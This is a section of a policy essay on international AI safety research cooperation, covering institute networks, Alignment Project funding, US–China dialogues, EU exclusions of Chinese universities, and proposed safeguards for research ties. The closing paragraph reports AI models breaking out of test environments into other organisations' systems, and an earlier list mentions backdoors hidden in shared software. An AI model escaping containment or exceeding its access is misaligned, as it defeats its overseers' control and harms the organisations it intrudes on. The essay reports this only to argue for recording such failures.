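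Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Joint guidance is closer to coordination. The American and British institutes collaborated on a joint testing exercise. The Japanese and South Korean institutes may be moving toward collaboration. In October 2026 the two held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 people over two days, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). The Korean side presented its model evaluations and its red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

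Such links are much weaker than those in a four-year consortium with shared staff and data. A member that left the network would lose little and could probably rejoin as easily as it left.

### States, companies and philanthropists

The largest joint fund among these bodies is the Alignment Project, which the UK institute launched in 2025. It funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners were in eight countries. About one application in thirteen succeeded, roughly half the rate for Horizon Europe proposals.

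Governments, companies and philanthropists fund cross-border AI safety research. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists backers including British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total, and Microsoft also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

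These sums are small compared with European research funding. The British government's offers under its Horizon Europe guarantee totalled about eighty times the first round of the Alignment Project. In October 2026 the EU opened a €15 million call, about half the size of that round, for a single project on scaling up high-performance AI models.

Governments also fund their own institutes, at very different levels. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

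### A shared report and the US–Chinese dialogues

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Contributors come from more than 30 countries, according to the University of Cambridge (2026). Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Singer is one of the contributors, but no other collaboration described here includes researchers from so many countries.

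The contributors are working together on a review of published research, which requires no joint laboratory, secret data or unreleased model. Security officials therefore have little reason to object. One contributor works at Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign specialists in AI safety.

Scientists from the US and China also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have produced joint statements. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run another dialogue and have compiled a glossary of AI terms in both languages. China Focus' prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that such research cooperation grew under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. Counts of joint papers would be a better test of whether research cooperation grew, but Bucknall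 and colleagues' data stop in 2022.

The claim about policy was soon out of date. China and the US launched an official AI dialogue in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September their presidents agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

Chinese officials and researchers have also shown interest in common testing. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group, proposed that the group explore mutual recognition of evaluation results between countries (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*, 2026). The institutes on both sides would first have to agree on methods, but the ten-member network is working out its methods without China.

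### New mandates in Washington and London

In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American centre to focus on the security of AI systems and on voluntary industry standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The US is therefore unlikely to support Chinese membership.

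The centre's weakness may matter more than its mandate. In 2026 one director lost the job within days and the next resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and prominence. The lack of publications already hurts foreign partners, who cannot build on results they have not seen.

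A law could give the centre more stability. In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The British institute is larger, and its government has tied it more closely to national defence. It was one of the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the institute keeps the UK in touch with both the US and China, and how delicate its position has become as calls for regulation grow. Its defence work may make it harder to share results with foreign researchers, although it has continued to coordinate the network and fund teams abroad.

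Three of the links described above now depend on the British institute, which coordinates the network, runs the secretariat of the international report and leads the Alignment Project. A change in British policy could weaken all three at once.

### Calls closed to Chinese universities and others

At the end of 2025 the European Commission announced that it would exclude Chinese universities from roughly half of Horizon Europe's calls. The ban covers the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with close ties to the Chinese military, as well as universities without such ties. Chinese teams usually had to pay for their own participation, so they mainly lose contact with European partners.

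Hladchenko's data suggest that the ban affects a type of link that was already weak. In papers with authors from three or more countries, the nine EU countries she studied often collaborated with China less than the countries' sizes would predict. In two-country papers, China was among their main partners, after other EU countries, the US and the UK. German and Chinese groups, for example, can still write such papers with national money. But coordinators have previously avoided partners whom the rules allowed, and European universities may also become wary of Chinese colleagues outside the closed calls.

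Switzerland now has access to the AI calls that the Commission restricts, but some uncertainty remains. Euresearch's *Topic Preview* (2026), a list of calls for Swiss applicants, includes the €15 million call on high-performance AI models but warns that restrictions may apply even though Switzerland is associated.

China has also introduced new export controls on AI. In an October 2026 analysis, Concordia AI concluded that these controls do not end the release of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Foreign safety researchers can therefore still examine these models without a Chinese partner.

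### How AI safety differs from other fields

If most of AI safety's international links run to the US, EU money probably matters less in this field than in those where Swiss and British teams lost projects. European researchers would probably lose more joint work from a break with American institutes and companies than from another exclusion from EU programmes.

Companies also have a role here that they lack in drought research or tropical medicine. The ten companies with the most AI safety articles wrote at most about 3% of the total from 2019 to 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, and much of their safety research never appears in journals. Companies like these control the most capable models, and if one refuses a university group access, a government grant cannot make up for the loss. The nearest equivalent of an association agreement would be a contract that gives outside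 researchers access for several years.

A further difference is that some barriers in AI are the purpose of the policy. The disputes that shut out Switzerland and the UK were about migration, market access and customs, and research suffered as a consequence. When the EU closes AI calls to Chinese universities, the research itself is the concern. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival:

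- Joint safety research may make AI more capable in general. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers is a safety technique that also made them more useful.
- The rival may gain more from the work than the country that shares it.
- The work may reveal secrets, as tests of whether a model can help to build weapons could.
- A partner may use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

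They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others do with AI are well suited to cooperation. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent during the Cold War by testing methods of nuclear verification together. Replacement money would be the wrong remedy for a deliberate barrier, but governments could publish a list of permitted topics, which might reassure scientists like the Americans who gave up Chinese projects without being under investigation. A harmless topic can become sensitive within a year, so governments would have to revise the list often.

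AI also changes faster than consortia form. The EU's call on high-performance models opened on 20 October 2026 and closes on 16 February 2027. If the Commission takes the permitted eight months to sign the grant, work will start a year after the call opened. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold. At a July workshop in Seoul, researchers discussed benchmarks on which models had overtaken the experts who grade them (FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)). A project designed around one generation of models may therefore begin after researchers have moved on to the next.

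This makes the consortium a poor model for AI safety, but it also makes exclusion more damaging. Swiss teams could rely on earlier grants during their first exclusion, but several generations of AI models would now be released during three years without contact.

### Promise replacement money early

Swiss researchers were promised replacement money within months of the 2014 vote, whereas British ministers extended their guarantee in stages. The funders of the Alignment Project could follow the Swiss example at little cost by agreeing in advance that if one funder withdraws, the others will fund its grants until they end. Replacing OpenAI's contribution, for example, would cost £5.6 million.

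The British case is also the best reason to doubt this measure, because coordinators dropped British teams that could still receive EU money. A guarantee would keep existing teams working, but it would probably not persuade foreign groups to start new projects with a country whose position is uncertain. It is worth having in AI safety mainly because it would cost little.

### Settle status before partners choose each other

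Late notice kept many British teams out of the 2024 consortia. To avoid this, the Commission would need to decide who may enter its restricted AI calls before it publishes them. It could also fix a team's eligibility from the day the call opens until the project ends. Institutes and companies that fund AI safety could do the same for foreign applicants.

However, governments often leave a country's status open on purpose. The EU has twice used access to research as leverage over Switzerland, and foreign ministers are unlikely to give up that leverage at researchers' request. There are also good reasons to keep some freedom to act, since an unconditional promise of access would have kept Russian public bodies in EU projects after the invasion of Ukraine. An exception for war and sanctions would cover that case, but a general exception for "security" would bring back most of the uncertainty.

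### Association after 2027

The next test of this measure is the EU's own programme, FP10, which starts in 2028. Laurin Reding of SwissCore, the Swiss research office in Brussels, writes in Euresearch's *Newsletter October 2026* (2026) that negotiators agree to keep the association of non-EU countries at its current level. But the Commission wants FP10 to share its work programmes with a new European Competitiveness Fund. The member states support this, but the European Parliament does not. Many associated countries still do not know how they would take part in the shared calls.

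The negotiators also agree to drop the clause reserving the programme for civilian research and to strengthen security requirements. Both changes are likely to affect AI because it has civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the Russell Group and the German U15, a group of large research universities, warned that rules favouring EU participants could weaken collaboration in key areas. They asked EU leaders to keep the programme open to all "trusted partners", according to Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026).

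The Parliament has proposed a "Trusted Partner" status for associated countries. Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, welcomes the idea in its *FP10 Position on Novel Association* (2026), but objects that it does not fully solve the problem of lengthy association procedures, which could interrupt partnerships between one programme and the next. It proposes a new category for closely associated countries. To qualify, a country would need a record of sustained participation and would have to respect EU values, intellectual property, data protection, research integrity and academic freedom. It would also have to be compatible with the EU's strategic interests. Countries in this category would get a faster procedure and could enter all calls by default, including strategic ones, with few restrictions.

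Default access to strategic calls would help AI research most, because it would end the late decisions about who may apply. The faster procedure would help less, because Switzerland and the UK lost access over political disputes rather than slow administration. A fast procedure has no effect if one side refuses to start it, so the new category would protect researchers only if their access continued while talks were stalled. Similar disputes could also block access again under the criterion on strategic interests, since a government could argue that almost any dispute affects those interests.

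The proposal would leave out much of the AI safety network in any case. The US and Singapore are not associated. Canada and South Korea have joined only Pillar II, and only recently, so they might not meet the test of sustained participation.

### Share the leading roles

When Swiss teams could not lead projects, they kept most of their places as ordinary partners, so the right to lead matters mostly for influence over later projects. In AI safety, the leading roles have become concentrated in London. The most central British universities lost the most after the Brexit vote, and the British institute is now similarly central in AI safety.

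The US led the network until late 2025, and the work continued when the UK took over. The handover turned out to be fortunate, because the American centre was soon without a permanent director. A standing deputy coordinator in another country and a second secretariat for the international report would make the next handover easier.

Shared leadership is a disadvantage in a field that moves quickly, because two governments take longer than one to approve a test or publish a warning. The leader of a project also sees everything in it, so a government has good reason to accept only a leader it fully trusts for tests related to biological weapons or cyberattacks. Rotating leadership therefore suits general guidance and literature reviews better than sensitive testing.

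### Keep doctoral exchange open

The Swiss School of Public Health lost a doctoral programme because of Switzerland's second exclusion, and a drop in the number of young researchers who moved may explain why bilateral links between the UK and the EU weakened after the Brexit vote. Doctoral students already take part in international AI safety work. For example, Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, belonged to the International AI Safety Report's writing group and co-wrote its section on what AI systems can currently do.

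National funders could pay for foreign students' places and visits even when a joint programme closes. In AI safety, exchanges of a few months might suit the pace of the field better than a full doctorate abroad.

Security officials will object that students take home what they learn, and that safety skills are hard to separate from the skills needed to build stronger models. This objection is serious for students from rival countries who would work inside a company or a government institute, but less so in a university group that publishes its results. Universities could limit access to unreleased models and sensitive data instead of barring students by nationality, though a small department may not be able to control that access properly.

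### Keep the staff who know the rules

Swiss TPH relied on its grants office to stay in EU consortia, and British universities had to rebuild similar expertise after 2024. In AI safety, staff in the network's coordinating team, the international report's secretariat and bridging organisations such as Concordia AI, which explains Chinese policy in English, do comparable work. If they leave, foreign partners no longer know whom to call or what a new rule means. The American centre has already lost some of its staff.

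This measure has the weakest evidence behind it, mostly testimony from people who work in such offices or depend on them. It also competes with research for scarce money. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, and a research group cannot spend much of that on an adviser. An office shared by many groups would cost less, and the network's members could pay for it together. Its staff still could not make up for a closed funding call or a refused visa.

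### Hold a second funding channel

Swiss teams could fall back on Weave and other joint schemes run by national funders. The Alignment Project already offers AI safety researchers an alternative to government grants. Its funders include companies, foundations and two governments, so a single dispute is unlikely to drive all of them out. The UK AI Security Institute says its own Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations, including foreign ones.

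Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon help fund this channel, but they all sell AI systems that the research could show to be unsafe. Researchers may avoid investigating this without anyone asking them to, much as coordinators avoided British partners without any rule against them. Public funders could reduce the problem by choosing the projects themselves and keeping the companies' share of the funding well below half.

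An international record of AI containment failures could be a second channel for information. In October 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They called for an international body to set best practices for alignment and containment, record containment failures and eventually make them public. Researchers in every country could then study the same incidents, even if their governments had stopped funding joint projects. But companies and governments would have to report their own failures, and the incidents that matter most for safety are often the ones they most want to keep secret.
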